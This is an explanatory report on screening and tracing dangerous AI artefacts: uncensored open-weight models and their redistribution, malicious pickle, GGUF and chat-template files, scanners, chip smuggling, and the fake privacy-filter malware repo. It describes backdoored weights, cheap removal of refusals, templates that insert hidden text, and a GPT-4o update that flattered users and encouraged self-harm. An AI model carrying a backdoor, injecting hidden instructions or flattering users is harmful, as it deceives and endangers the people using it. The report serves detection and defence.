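# Detecting dangerous AI models and chips after they are copied or resold

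## What counts as a dangerous AI artefact, and what does it mean to detect one?

Artificial intelligence depends on trained models, which are computer files, and on the specialised chips that train and run them. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and publish them under licences, and governments decide which countries may buy advanced chips. These restrictions bind the first recipient fairly well, but others later copy and change the models, and dealers resell the chips. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular file or machine is dangerous then has to examine it or whatever trail it has left.

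### Models, servers and the hands they pass through

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and anyone who has one can run the model on their own computer without telling anybody. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them for download, and these models are usually called "open-weight". Weights could also be stolen, though no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists.

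People mostly find open-weight models on model repositories, public sites where anyone can upload and download them. The largest is the Hub, run by the company Hugging Face, which held more than 2 million models when Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied its download records for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Each entry, called a repo, normally has a model card, a page where the uploader describes the model.

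Many of those models are derivatives of earlier ones. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* distinguishes four kinds. A finetune is the original after further training on new data. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only on top of the original. A merge combines two or more models, and a quantised version stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. Quantisation lets people run models that would otherwise be too large for their computers. A model with 24 billion weights takes up 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 12 at 4 bits, which a good home computer can hold. In a sample of the most popular models, Longpre and colleagues found that quantised ones rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models for easier use accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

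A model can pass through many hands this way. The French company Mistral AI published a model called Mistral-Small-24B. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an edition of it from the creator of a popular family of uncensored models. In an uncensored model, someone has deliberately removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Other accounts then repackaged that edition 73 times on Hugging Face. Garcia, May and colleagues at 10a Labs (2026) traced this chain in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* and also found 77 software projects that connect to Venice's service or use its edition. These projects include coding assistants, chatbots and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. A person who installs one of these programs may be four steps removed from Mistral and may never have heard of anyone in between.

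Hardware makes similar trips. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Buyers usually get them inside a server, a computer that holds several chips along with their memory and cooling. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an indictment that details one order of 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 per server. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors allege that soon afterwards a participant in the scheme emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. No court had tested the charges when the newspaper reported them.

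### Four dangers that need different tests

The word "dangerous" covers at least four conditions here, and a test for one of them is close to useless for the rest.

Opening a model file can harm the computer. Some model file formats can store program instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions when it loads the file, even if the model itself works perfectly. Because the danger lies in how the file is built, a scanner can look for it without running the model or knowing what it has learned, much as antivirus software examines an email attachment.

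Weights can also contain a backdoor. The file holds only numbers, and the model behaves normally until a particular input makes it do something its user never asked for. A tester who does not know that input sees nothing wrong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through the long chains described above, with many rounds of modification and redistribution in several jurisdictions, and that a single participant can insert a backdoor. Everyone further down the chain can then inherit it.

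Other models openly help with harmful things when asked. A tester can check for this by making a harmful request and reading the answer, but a model's willingness to help doesn't show that it is able to. Willingness is cheap to change. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for less than $200 of computing. Ability is much harder to add, and a small model that never refuses may know little that would help someone do harm. In the collection that Garcia and colleagues assembled, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops.

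On this view, one inexpensive alteration can remove the refusals from a highly capable model. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to test open-weight models after deliberate tampering, and they knew of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test beforehand. Counting refusals in the published version could not have shown whether a retrained version would reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found that versions it had retrained for harmful use still did not reach that threshold.

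With chips, the danger comes from diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which its sale was not authorised. An H100 in Kuala Lumpur is physically the same as an H100 in Shenzhen, so examining the chip cannot reveal diversion. An investigator needs to know where the chip is, who has it and what the law was on the day it moved. US rules required a licence to send such servers to China but, at the time of the alleged shipments, not to Malaysia. The rules also change, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports a newer licence requirement for five countries.

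### A copied file and a single object

Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, takes little storage and bandwidth, and sends no signal to the developer. As a result, nobody can say how many copies exist or recall them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it kept on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Hugging Face could delete the repo, which would put off many casual users, but copies already downloaded would still work.

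Copying also helps the examiner. Anyone who can download a suspicious model can study it for as long as they like. Exact copies match bit for bit, so the findings apply to all of them and can be shared with everyone who holds the same file. This advantage shrinks once somebody has quantised or retrained the model, because the bits then differ even if the behaviour hardly does.

A server can be in only one place at a time, so one that has been moved to China is no longer in Malaysia, and one seized by customs officers never reaches the buyer. It has serial numbers, and it must be physically transported, usually with a packing list that records it. Labels and paperwork are less reliable than they seem, since US officials say that smugglers have tampered with both. Power demand is stronger evidence, because large numbers of servers need a building with a very large electricity supply.

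That last property matters in a case in which the U.S. Department of Justice has charged three people. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that about $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a company in Bangkok on paper, but prosecutors allege they actually went to China. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space the servers would need, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running. Nvidia disputes that this was a warning sign, arguing that a start-up can use the servers to raise money for a building.

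A model's developer can download any public copy within the hour, but a company that has sold a chip or server must ask the current owner about it, send an inspector, or have built something into the hardware beforehand.

### Screening and tracing

"Detection" can mean screening, which is examining an artefact to decide whether it is dangerous, or tracing, which is establishing where it came from or where it is now. For tracing a model, Casper and colleagues ask which model it is and what has happened to it since its release. Detecting a diverted chip consists almost entirely of tracing.

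For models, screening and tracing work best together. If a screener shows that a model is uncensored and a tracer shows that 73 repos descend from it, all 73 are strongly suspect but not proven uncensored, because later training could have changed any of them. The simplest way to learn a model's ancestry is to read its model card, where Hugging Face provides a field for the base model, though uploaders can leave it blank. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record derivations, among other things, because the site's own records often lacked them, and Garcia and colleagues could not establish the base model for 777 of their 12,360 repos. Where the field is blank or false, a tracer has to compare the model's weights with an attested reference, an original checkpoint whose identity its publisher has vouched for.

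*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that watermarks and provenance records, which trace a model's output to its source, help assign responsibility after misuse but cannot prevent it. Effective screening, by contrast, can keep a dangerous file off a repository.

### How to measure a screen

Most screens score each item and flag those above a chosen threshold. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of dangerous items that the screen flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous items and usually more of the harmless ones too.

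Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare screens without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect screen gives 1.

A screen can have a high AUROC and still be useless. One that ranks 10% of harmless models above every dangerous model and the rest below has an AUROC of 0.9, but it cannot catch any dangerous model without also flagging 10% of the harmless ones. A screen that ranks 80% of dangerous models above every harmless model and scatters the other 20% at random among the harmless ones also has an AUROC of 0.9 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), but it catches 80% of the dangerous models with no false alarms.

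Somebody looking at a flagged model wants to know something else again, namely how likely the alarm is to be right. That depends on prevalence, the share of all items that really are dangerous:

share of alarms that are correct = (detection rate × prevalence) ÷ [detection rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator counts the correct alarms, and the denominator adds the false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand models in a repository of 2 million has a backdoor. A screen with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 1,900 of the 2,000 bad models and 19,980 good ones, so fewer than 9% of its alarms would be correct. If one model in ten had a backdoor, about 91% of the same screen's alarms would be correct. At one in a thousand, the false positive rate would have to fall below about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

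One way to raise the prevalence before screening is to look only where dangerous models are likely to be. Garcia and colleagues searched Hugging Face for telltale keywords and the output of known producers, which yielded 17,727 candidates. They then used an AI model, GPT-5, to sort the candidates, and it kept about 70%. The search misses uncensored models with bland names from unknown accounts. They also did not check the sorting against human judgement or measure its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) or its recall (the share of uncensored models it catches), so the true share of uncensored models among the candidates could differ from 70%.

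The formula also applies to chip buyers. If most start-ups that order more servers than they can yet house are honest, flagging buyers on that sign alone will produce mostly false alarms. Nvidia's reply is reasonable on this point, but the risk of a false alarm doesn't justify skipping a phone call about an order worth $2.5 billion.

### Disagreement about what is dangerous

These measures all assume that someone has already sorted the dangerous items from the harmless ones. That sorting is fairly uncontroversial for malicious code and planted backdoors, but not for uncensored models. Garcia and colleagues classed 25% of 1,643 applications built on such models as explicitly malicious. The other 75% were ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Counting the ambiguous applications as dangerous quadruples the prevalence, which changes the measured quality of any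 screen even if the screen itself stays the same.

The same artefact is often used for both research and abuse. The best-known technique for removing refusals comes from an academic study of how models refuse. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research and decentralised power among the benefits of open weights, and misuse that nobody can monitor among the risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

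Governments and companies have not settled the matter either. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as they became more capable. The paper describes Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones, though OpenAI has also released the open-weight gpt-oss models.

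Some of the disagreement about what counts as dangerous comes from measuring different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Another copy of an uncensored model adds almost no risk if anyone who wants the model can already get it. A test of the copy's behaviour would still give the same alarming result as a test of the first, and both findings can be right. The report also warns that small additions to risk can accumulate into a large one, so a policy that allows every release that adds little risk has no obvious point at which to stop.

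The argument over dangerous chips is about buyers and countries, because the same H100 can train a medical model or a military one. This can lead to odd results. Engadget reports that in 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a newer chip than the H100s that prosecutors say were in servers shipped there illegally.

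## How do copies of a model spread, and what does removing one achieve?

The effect of removing a dangerous model from the site that hosts it depends on how many other copies exist, who made them and where they are. Researchers began counting uncensored models on a large scale only in 2025, and their counts differ.

### From a public release to a malware generator

The creator of the Dolphin family of models turned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, into an uncensored model called Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral. People usually run such models at home from compressed copies, and many get them from Ollama, a program for running models locally that has its own registry. Ollama offers Dolphin models by default, so a programmer can add one to an application with a single command. A user of GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on Dolphin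 2.6 Mixtral. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which traces this route, notes that such programs don't alter the model any further. They are malicious because of the instructions they send to the model and the tools they connect it to.

If Mistral AI withdrew Mixtral, the Dolphin version would still work because it is a complete set of weights. If Hugging Face deleted the Dolphin version, Ollama could still supply its own copy. If Ollama deleted that too, new users of the two programs would have to find the file elsewhere, but existing users would be unaffected.

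An application can also hide which model it runs. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) examined Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. The researchers learned from users' discussions that the service was running compressed copies of two Dolphin models under the names "LLMv1" and "LLMv2". Someone tracing those two models from Hugging Face to the applications that use them would have lost track of them at this point.

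### Producers and redistributors

Garcia and colleagues tried to count all the uncensored models and related datasets on Hugging Face. They searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and included everything published by 15 prolific producers. This gave them 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 classified 3,471 of these as original uncensored models, 8,164 as compressed copies of such models, 547 as merges and 178 as datasets for removing safeguards, but its classifications were not checked.

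Garcia and colleagues found at least 1,055 accounts that make the original models (producers) and at least 1,011 that compress other people's models and upload them again (redistributors). Only 24% of the producers also redistribute. The researchers saw no sign that the two groups coordinate, and the groups have no need to, since the originals are public. The largest redistributor, an account called mradermacher, takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with them.

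Originals have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but the distribution is very uneven. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or 9.4 each, while everyone else's average 1.9. Redistribution is even more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. Mradermacher made 2,905, Triangle104 made 936 and a third account made 364.

The search method may have exaggerated this concentration, because a complete crawl of an account finds everything it has uploaded, whereas a keyword search finds only models with revealing names or descriptions. But Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used only keywords and also found that mradermacher had the most repos, 18.5% of those he collected. In Garcia and colleagues' data, the account's copies make up about 24% of all the models. A few accounts therefore do seem to dominate, though the exact extent is uncertain.

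In the 22 months before November 2025, producers published about 89 originals a month. Then someone released a tool that automated the removal of refusals, and the rate rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Garcia and colleagues attribute 54% of the originals published in early 2026 to this tool. That leaves roughly 155 a month made without it, still well above the old rate, so the tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Its share might be higher than 54%, though, because 21% of originals carry no record of how producers made them.

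Growth in applications that use or recommend an uncensored model accelerated in mid-2025, before the tool existed. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 of these applications on GitHub, with new ones appearing at about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. They link the acceleration to improvements to Ollama. This is plausible, since 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their documentation and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The link would be more convincing with a comparison to the growth of AI applications in general over the same months.

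The 25% of applications classed as explicitly malicious come to 411. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read through GitHub projects for a week and found 229 that used uncensored models. They considered only 14 of these (6%) to be built for malicious services, all of them sexual role-play or storytelling, and thought most of the rest had benign purposes. Their projects were older and they defined malice differently, so the two percentages don't contradict each other, though only the 6% is based on human judgement.

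### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104 candidates on Hugging Face. They found most of the candidates by searching for words such as "uncensored" and the rest by looking up well-known model names, a directory of models and existing applications. They present the 11,598 as a find among more than 700,000 models, but that was the platform's total in June 2024, and they examined far fewer. Dividing 11,598 by 700,000 would therefore be a poor estimate of how common uncensored models are.

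Lin and colleagues found a clever way to sort the candidates. Downloading and testing thousands of models takes too long, and many model cards don't mention safeguards. But a card may name the model's base or training data, and this can be enough to judge the model. One card had no information about refusals but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material. Lin and colleagues linked each model and dataset to whatever people had made from it and converted each item's description into numbers. They then trained a neural network to judge each item from its own description and those of the items linked to it.

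On 2,436 models that the researchers had already labelled, this method had a precision and a recall of about 99%. A keyword search alone had a precision of 83% and a recall of 74%. Because the labels also came from written descriptions, these figures mostly measure agreement with what uploaders claim. In a smaller test that ran the models themselves, 84 models classified as uncensored answered 69% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 models classified as censored. Cautious wording in a model's description can cause errors. The method misclassified one of Meta's small Llama models, which has safety training, because its model card warned that the output could be unpredictable.

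Sokhansanj's count is simpler. He searched for a list of keywords, removed models that don't generate text and kept the doubtful cases, which left 8,608 repos from 1,303 accounts. One of his keywords was "roleplay", which can describe a model with its safeguards intact. He tested 20 of the modified models with harmful requests, and they complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models. This is evidence that people do remove safeguards successfully, but it doesn't establish how many of the other 8,588 repos belong in the count. Sokhansanj (2026) published a two-page notice on the article the following January, which readers who need the exact figures may also want to check.

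| | Data collected up to | Sorting method | Models counted | Compressed copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Neural network using descriptions and ancestry | 11,598 | 75% |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords and exclusion rules | 8,608 | about 48% |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | GPT-5 | 12,182, including merges | 67% |

Two of the totals are close, but largely by coincidence. Garcia and colleagues left out everything published before 2024, while Lin and colleagues went back to March 2022. Garcia and colleagues also counted only models from which someone had intentionally removed the safeguards, whereas Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including several that their developers had never trained to refuse. One of these is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary release and the most downloaded model on their list.

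Compressed copies make up a large proportion of all three counts, so a headline figure of 12,000 uncensored models does not mean that people removed safeguards 12,000 separate times. Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to about 3,000 and Garcia and colleagues' to about 4,000.

Of the models Lin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had marked only 1,916 (16.52%) as unsuitable for all audiences. Lin and colleagues treat this mark as the platform's sign that a model breaks its content policy. Some of the unmarked models may not break the policy, given the broad definition. The mark is only a label on the model's page, and anyone can still download the model. According to the researchers, the platform's moderators relied on user reports and didn't search for such models themselves.

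### What download counts can show

Estimates of total downloads disagree even more than counts of models do, although downloads might seem a better guide to the danger than the number of repos, since a copy that nobody wants does little harm. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which comes to about 179 million in total. Two months later Sokhansanj found 43.1 million.

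Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of models. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on Lin and colleagues' list are ordinary releases by Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI, and they make up about 40% of the total. Sokhansanj's figure is a better guide to scale. Together, the modified models he could track had been downloaded about as often as one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million downloads. He had no download figures for almost a tenth of his repositories.

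Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts any request for a model file, including requests from bots and from programs that fetch a model every time a developer tests some software. The same person may also download a model again on each new rented computer. Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and could count each user at most once a day. They still found that automatic software kept fetching old models that hardly anyone used, so they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

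Other errors make download counts too low. A company can download a file once and serve it to thousands of customers, so Muah.AI's 14,000 users might appear in the statistics as two downloads. Hugging Face's count also leaves out copies that people get from Ollama or from a friend's hard drive. Download counts also don't measure how often people run the model afterward, and WYSU (2026) points out that its developer cannot monitor this either.

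Lambert and Brand defend download counts as a rough measure of use because the counts follow the same trends as other evidence, such as traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But their argument covers about 1,500 mainstream models and is hard to extend to uncensored ones. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. For other uncensored models, there is almost no independent record of use to compare with the downloads.

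Download counts can still show roughly which accounts people rely on. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created in the year to August 2025, the redistributor lmstudio-community had 16.4% of all downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Most of these downloads are unrelated to uncensored models, but they show that people now commonly get models from someone other than the maker. The counts can't be used to judge whether a removal worked, because Hugging Face's counter stops when a repo is deleted, regardless of what happens to the copies people already have.

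### The LLaMA leak

The best-known attempt to recall a model's weights involved a model that posed no special danger. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users' computers send pieces of a file directly to each other. Nobody had to break into Meta's systems, because Meta was already sending the files to outsiders.

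Meta responded with takedown requests, and in March GitHub disabled a project that helped people download the weights. The requests worked on pages that a company controlled, but no company controlled the torrent, and the weights stayed in circulation. It is hard to say whether the takedowns slowed anyone down, partly because in July Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. By September 2025, Llama models were the most common starting point for uncensoring, accounting for 4,386 of the repos that Sokhansanj collected.

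Today's uncensored models are easier to remove than that torrent in one respect, because most of the known copies are on ordinary websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and the companies that run these sites can delete them. A member of the US Congress who saw a demonstration of such models in April 2026 said they were available on "kind of the black market", but WYSU pointed out in its report that neither site is a black market.

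### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose that a platform, or several working together, finds and removes each public copy of a model with probability *p*, and that its success with one copy tells us nothing about its success with another. If the model has *n* copies, then

chance that every public copy disappears = *p*ⁿ

If *p* is 0.9, which is generous, an original with the average 2.4 compressed copies gives *n* = 3.4, and the chance of removing them all is about 70% (73% for three copies and 66% for four). For the producer whose models average 9.4 compressed copies, *n* is 10.4 and the chance falls to about 33%. To raise it to 90%, the platform would have to find and remove 99% of the copies.

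Lin and colleagues measured 16.52%, far below these figures. Even if every mark on a page had been a deletion, the same arithmetic would give a model with 3.4 copies about a 0.2% chance of disappearing completely.

The weakest assumption here is that each copy's removal is independent of the others, so the real chance of removing them all could be higher or lower. If finding one copy lets a platform recognise the rest, they will tend to be removed or missed together, and the chance of removing them all approaches 90% however many there are. But a single copy on a site that ignores the request reduces the chance to zero. This is common. Lin and colleagues looked for their uncensored models on five other platforms and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. They searched by the original author and model name, so they would have missed renamed copies. Hugging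 Face could have deleted every copy it had of those models, and they would still have been available elsewhere.

None of this applies to private downloads, and anyone who has saved the file can upload it again. The formula describes how hard it becomes for a new person to find the model in public, which is probably the most that removal can change.

### Does it matter whose copy is removed?

Garcia and colleagues conclude from their data that removing a producer's upload doesn't meaningfully reduce a model's availability. They describe the redistributors as the system's bottleneck, where action against a few accounts would have the largest effect.

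Good evidence supports their argument about producers when a model is popular. If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 originals, the 8,164 compressed copies would remain. These copies are about as unsafe as the originals. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

But with an average of 2.4 copies, there may still be many originals that nobody has copied, for which the producer's upload is the only public copy. Garcia and colleagues do not report how many there are. They also say that a model nobody has compressed is not, in practice, widely available to application developers. If so, removing an original before a redistributor copies it could achieve a great deal, and it would be useful to know how many days or weeks redistributors usually take to do so.

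Sokhansanj's download figures also bear on their argument, but his figure for compressed models is too doubtful to settle it. He found that compressed models made up 47.5% of the repos in his data but only 10.1% of downloads, and he concluded that people mostly want the uncompressed versions, which are easier to alter further. If so, deleting the originals would cut off most of the traffic. However, 10.1% of his total is about 4.4 million downloads, and he credits 9.2 million to mradermacher alone, an account that mostly uploads compressed models. The two figures can hardly both be right. He inferred compression from the labels on each repo, which were often missing or unclear, so he may have counted many compressed models as uncompressed.

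The disappearance of one redistributor, Triangle104, is close to a test of what removal achieves. Some time after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data, the account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. The researchers don't say whether the platform or the owner removed it. They assert that its 936 copies persist elsewhere, but give no count of those that survive.

The loss was probably smaller than the number of repos suggests, because Triangle104 gave each compression level of a model its own repo, while many uploaders put several in one. Its *Llama* collection lists six repos for one model and at least five for an uncensored version of Llama 3.1. If the whole account followed this pattern, its 936 repos held between 156 and 187 different models. Even if we count every repo as a separate copy, the account's disappearance lowers the average from 2.4 compressed copies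 per original to 2.1. In the example above, this raises the chance of completely removing an average model from 70% to 72%. Removing all three of the largest redistributors would raise it to about 80%.

That is a real improvement for action against three accounts, but it assumes that nobody takes their place. Compressing a model requires no special skill, the tools are free, and Hugging Face offers a service that does it. About a thousand other redistributors are already active. A large one like mradermacher may be hard to replace at first because people know where to send their requests, but it is unknown whether they would send them to someone else instead. A researcher could find out by listing the originals that Triangle104 had copied and counting the compressed copies of each before the account vanished, a week afterwards and six months afterwards.

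Deleting whole accounts would also remove many models that aren't uncensored copies. The smallest of the three accounts hosts more than 26,000 models, of which Garcia and colleagues identified 364 as uncensored copies, so deleting it would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. They put uncensored models at 80% of mradermacher's output, which would make that account a much better target, but it is unclear how they calculated these shares. For example, they give 6% for the smallest account, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%.

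Their data on applications suggest that there may be a narrower place to intervene than the redistributors. The Dolphin family alone powers 499 of the 1,643 applications they found, which they attribute mainly to its place in Ollama's registry. Removing one family from one registry is far less work than pursuing a thousand accounts on Hugging Face. It would disrupt new installations of many of those applications, at least until developers switched to another source.

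## How are model files screened for malicious code?

A platform can remove a dangerous file only after somebody has recognised it. The work needed to recognise malicious code depends heavily on the file's format.

### Why opening a model can run a program

Programmers often save data from Python, the main language of AI software, in a format called pickle. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. To restore one layer of a model, the instructions might tell Python to fetch the function that builds tables of numbers, give it a million numbers stored in the file, and save the result under the layer's name. Python normally runs whatever function the instructions name. If the file's author has named one that runs operating-system commands, it can run a malicious command while the model is loading.

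PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has long saved them as pickles inside a compressed archive. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using PyTorch files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the computer. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two more malicious PyTorch files, found by another security company, ReversingLabs. Each opened a connection that let a stranger run commands on the user's machine. The files had apparently been on the site for more than eight months, but they looked more like tests of a technique than a working attack.

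Some repos also contain ordinary Python code. A model with an unusual design may need code that the standard loading software lacks, so the uploader includes that code with the weights, and the software runs it if the user agrees. Around 45,000 repos on five model-sharing sites, including Hugging Face and ModelScope, contain custom code. Most of this code is needed for the model to work, so a scanner can't treat its presence alone as a warning.

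Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid the problem with pickle. A safetensors file holds the weights and their names and sizes, and it cannot name a function. The loading software also rejects a file if its declared contents don't fill it exactly, as the security researcher Düzgün explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026).

People who run compressed (quantised) models at home mostly use the GGUF format. Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, counted more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and put GGUF's share at about 88%. The software project NobodyWho says GGUF is popular because it is convenient, since a GGUF file combines what a safetensors repo spreads over many small files. The GGUF file also contains the chat template.

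A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text a language model works on. It marks who wrote each message and can add further text, such as standing instructions. It runs before every reply. JFrog, a software security company, knows of only one publicly reported case in which loading a GGUF model file could run harmful code through the template. That case affected versions of the Python library llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72. Elsewhere the template runs in a restricted environment and can't access the operating system.

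A chat template can still insert text into the conversation that the user never sees. This applies to safetensors models too, because their templates come in a separate file in the same repository. A safetensors file is much safer to open than a pickle file, but the format doesn't protect against other files the uploader includes.

| | What it holds | Main risk | What a scanner examines |
|---|---|---|---|
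| Pickle, including many PyTorch files | Instructions for rebuilding the model | Loading can call any function the file names | The functions and what the file passes to them |
| Custom loading code | Python programs | The code runs with the user's own permissions | The source code |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and chat template | Hidden text in the template, or a program in a part that nothing reads | The template and any bytes after the weights |
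| Safetensors | Weights with their names and sizes | Very little in the file itself | The other files in the repo |

### What a scanner does

A scanner first identifies the format from the file's contents, because an uploader can give a file any name. If the file is a pickle, the scanner reads its instructions without running them and lists every function they refer to. Hugging Face uses a tool called Picklescan for this.

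The scanner then checks the functions named in the file against a list. A blocklist contains functions known to be dangerous, such as those that start other programs, and the scanner flags any file that names one. This produces few false alarms, but Python and its add-on libraries offer so many functions that nobody can list all the harmful ones. An allowlist contains only the functions that a model plausibly needs, and the scanner flags everything else. This catches harmful functions that nobody anticipated, but it also flags harmless models with unusual contents. PyTorch's ordinary loading function has a built-in allowlist and, since version 2.6, has by default blocked calls to anything that isn't on it.

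Neither list helps if the scanner misreads the file. In February 2025, ReversingLabs showed that malformed files had passed Hugging Face's scanner. Hugging Face then deleted the files and improved the scanner.

Lists of suspicious functions are less useful for custom Python code, because harmless programs also download data and start other programs. Taint analysis instead examines how the code connects these steps. The scanner marks any data that enters the program from outside, such as text from a website, and follows it from one variable to the next. If the text ends up in a function that runs commands, whoever controls the website can run commands on the user's computer. Taint analysis can reveal a dangerous program even if each line looks ordinary, but it also flags code that is careless rather than malicious.

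Platforms also run antivirus software, which compares files with known malware. Hugging Face runs this check only on files under 2 GB, according to its documentation as cited in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide to the attack that Düzgün found. This excludes many language models, since even at 4 bits per weight, a model with more than about 4 billion weights exceeds the limit.

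For GGUF files, a scanner can also read the template and look for text that doesn't belong there, such as instructions to run a command or a passage that appears only after a certain phrase. Pillar Security argues that this is technically easy, because a template always does the same thing with the same input and anyone who reads it can find the extra logic. But few people treat templates as code that needs checking. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, which surveys templates in public GGUF files, likewise notes that most practitioners can see little of what their models are told.

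Much of the reading could probably be automated. Pillar Security reports that only around 2,600 of the quantised models include distinct chat templates. If the rest reuse familiar ones, a scanner could clear them by exact comparison and leave a few thousand for a person or a slower program to read. It could also compare each template with the one the original developer published. A difference would justify a closer look but would not prove the template malicious, since redistributors may also change templates to fix mistakes.

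The other check is arithmetic. A GGUF file begins with a table that gives the position and size of every block of weights, so a scanner can calculate where the file ought to end:

unexplained bytes = file size − (start of the weights section + end of the last block within that section)

Suppose the weights section of a GGUF file starts at byte 6,000,000 and the last block ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later. The file should then be 5,006,000,000 bytes long, plus or minus a little padding. If it is 11 million bytes longer, it contains something the model doesn't need. Programs that run GGUF models never read the extra bytes and give no warning about them. A scanner needs only the beginning of the file and its total length to do this calculation, so it doesn't have to download gigabytes of weights.

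### The false privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter (openai/privacy-filter on Hugging Face), an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Soon afterwards a repo called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared, with a nearly identical model card that linked to OpenAI's own documentation. On 7 May researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in it. They describe the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

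The copied card differed from the original only in telling users to download the repo and start the model with a script. The script first ran decoy code that imitated a model in training. Then a function named to look like a routine integrity check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

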